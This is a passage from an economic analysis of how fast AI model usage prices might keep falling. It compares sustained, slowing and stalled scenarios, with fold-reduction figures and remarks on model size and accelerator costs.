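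Sustaining the decline for five years would be much harder, because the price would have to fall 370,000-fold. The same generous allowances would account for all but a 2,000-fold reduction. If the rest came entirely from model size, a 70-billion-parameter model would have to shrink to 35 million parameters without losing the capability. That could happen for a narrow skill, such as sorting emails, but seems unlikely for work that needs broad knowledge.

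In the slowing case, the total decline never exceeds 169-fold. This case most closely matches how the prices of individual capabilities have changed as those capabilities aged, although it is an assumption that the rate halves each year. Prices for capabilities that are only a few months old would probably fall faster at first.

The stalled case would require progress in models and software to stop, or providers to keep the savings. Zhu's index gives this case limited support, because quality-adjusted prices did not clearly fall in the first seven months of 2026, but that period ended just as the summer's large price cuts began. Prices could rise for a while if accelerator rents kept going up and nothing else improved.

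The average price decline could remain fast even if each capability's price falls more slowly over time, because new capabilities have the most room to get cheaper. A 13-fold average decline could therefore last as long as developers keep reaching new levels of performance, but someone who needs only an old capability would save much less.
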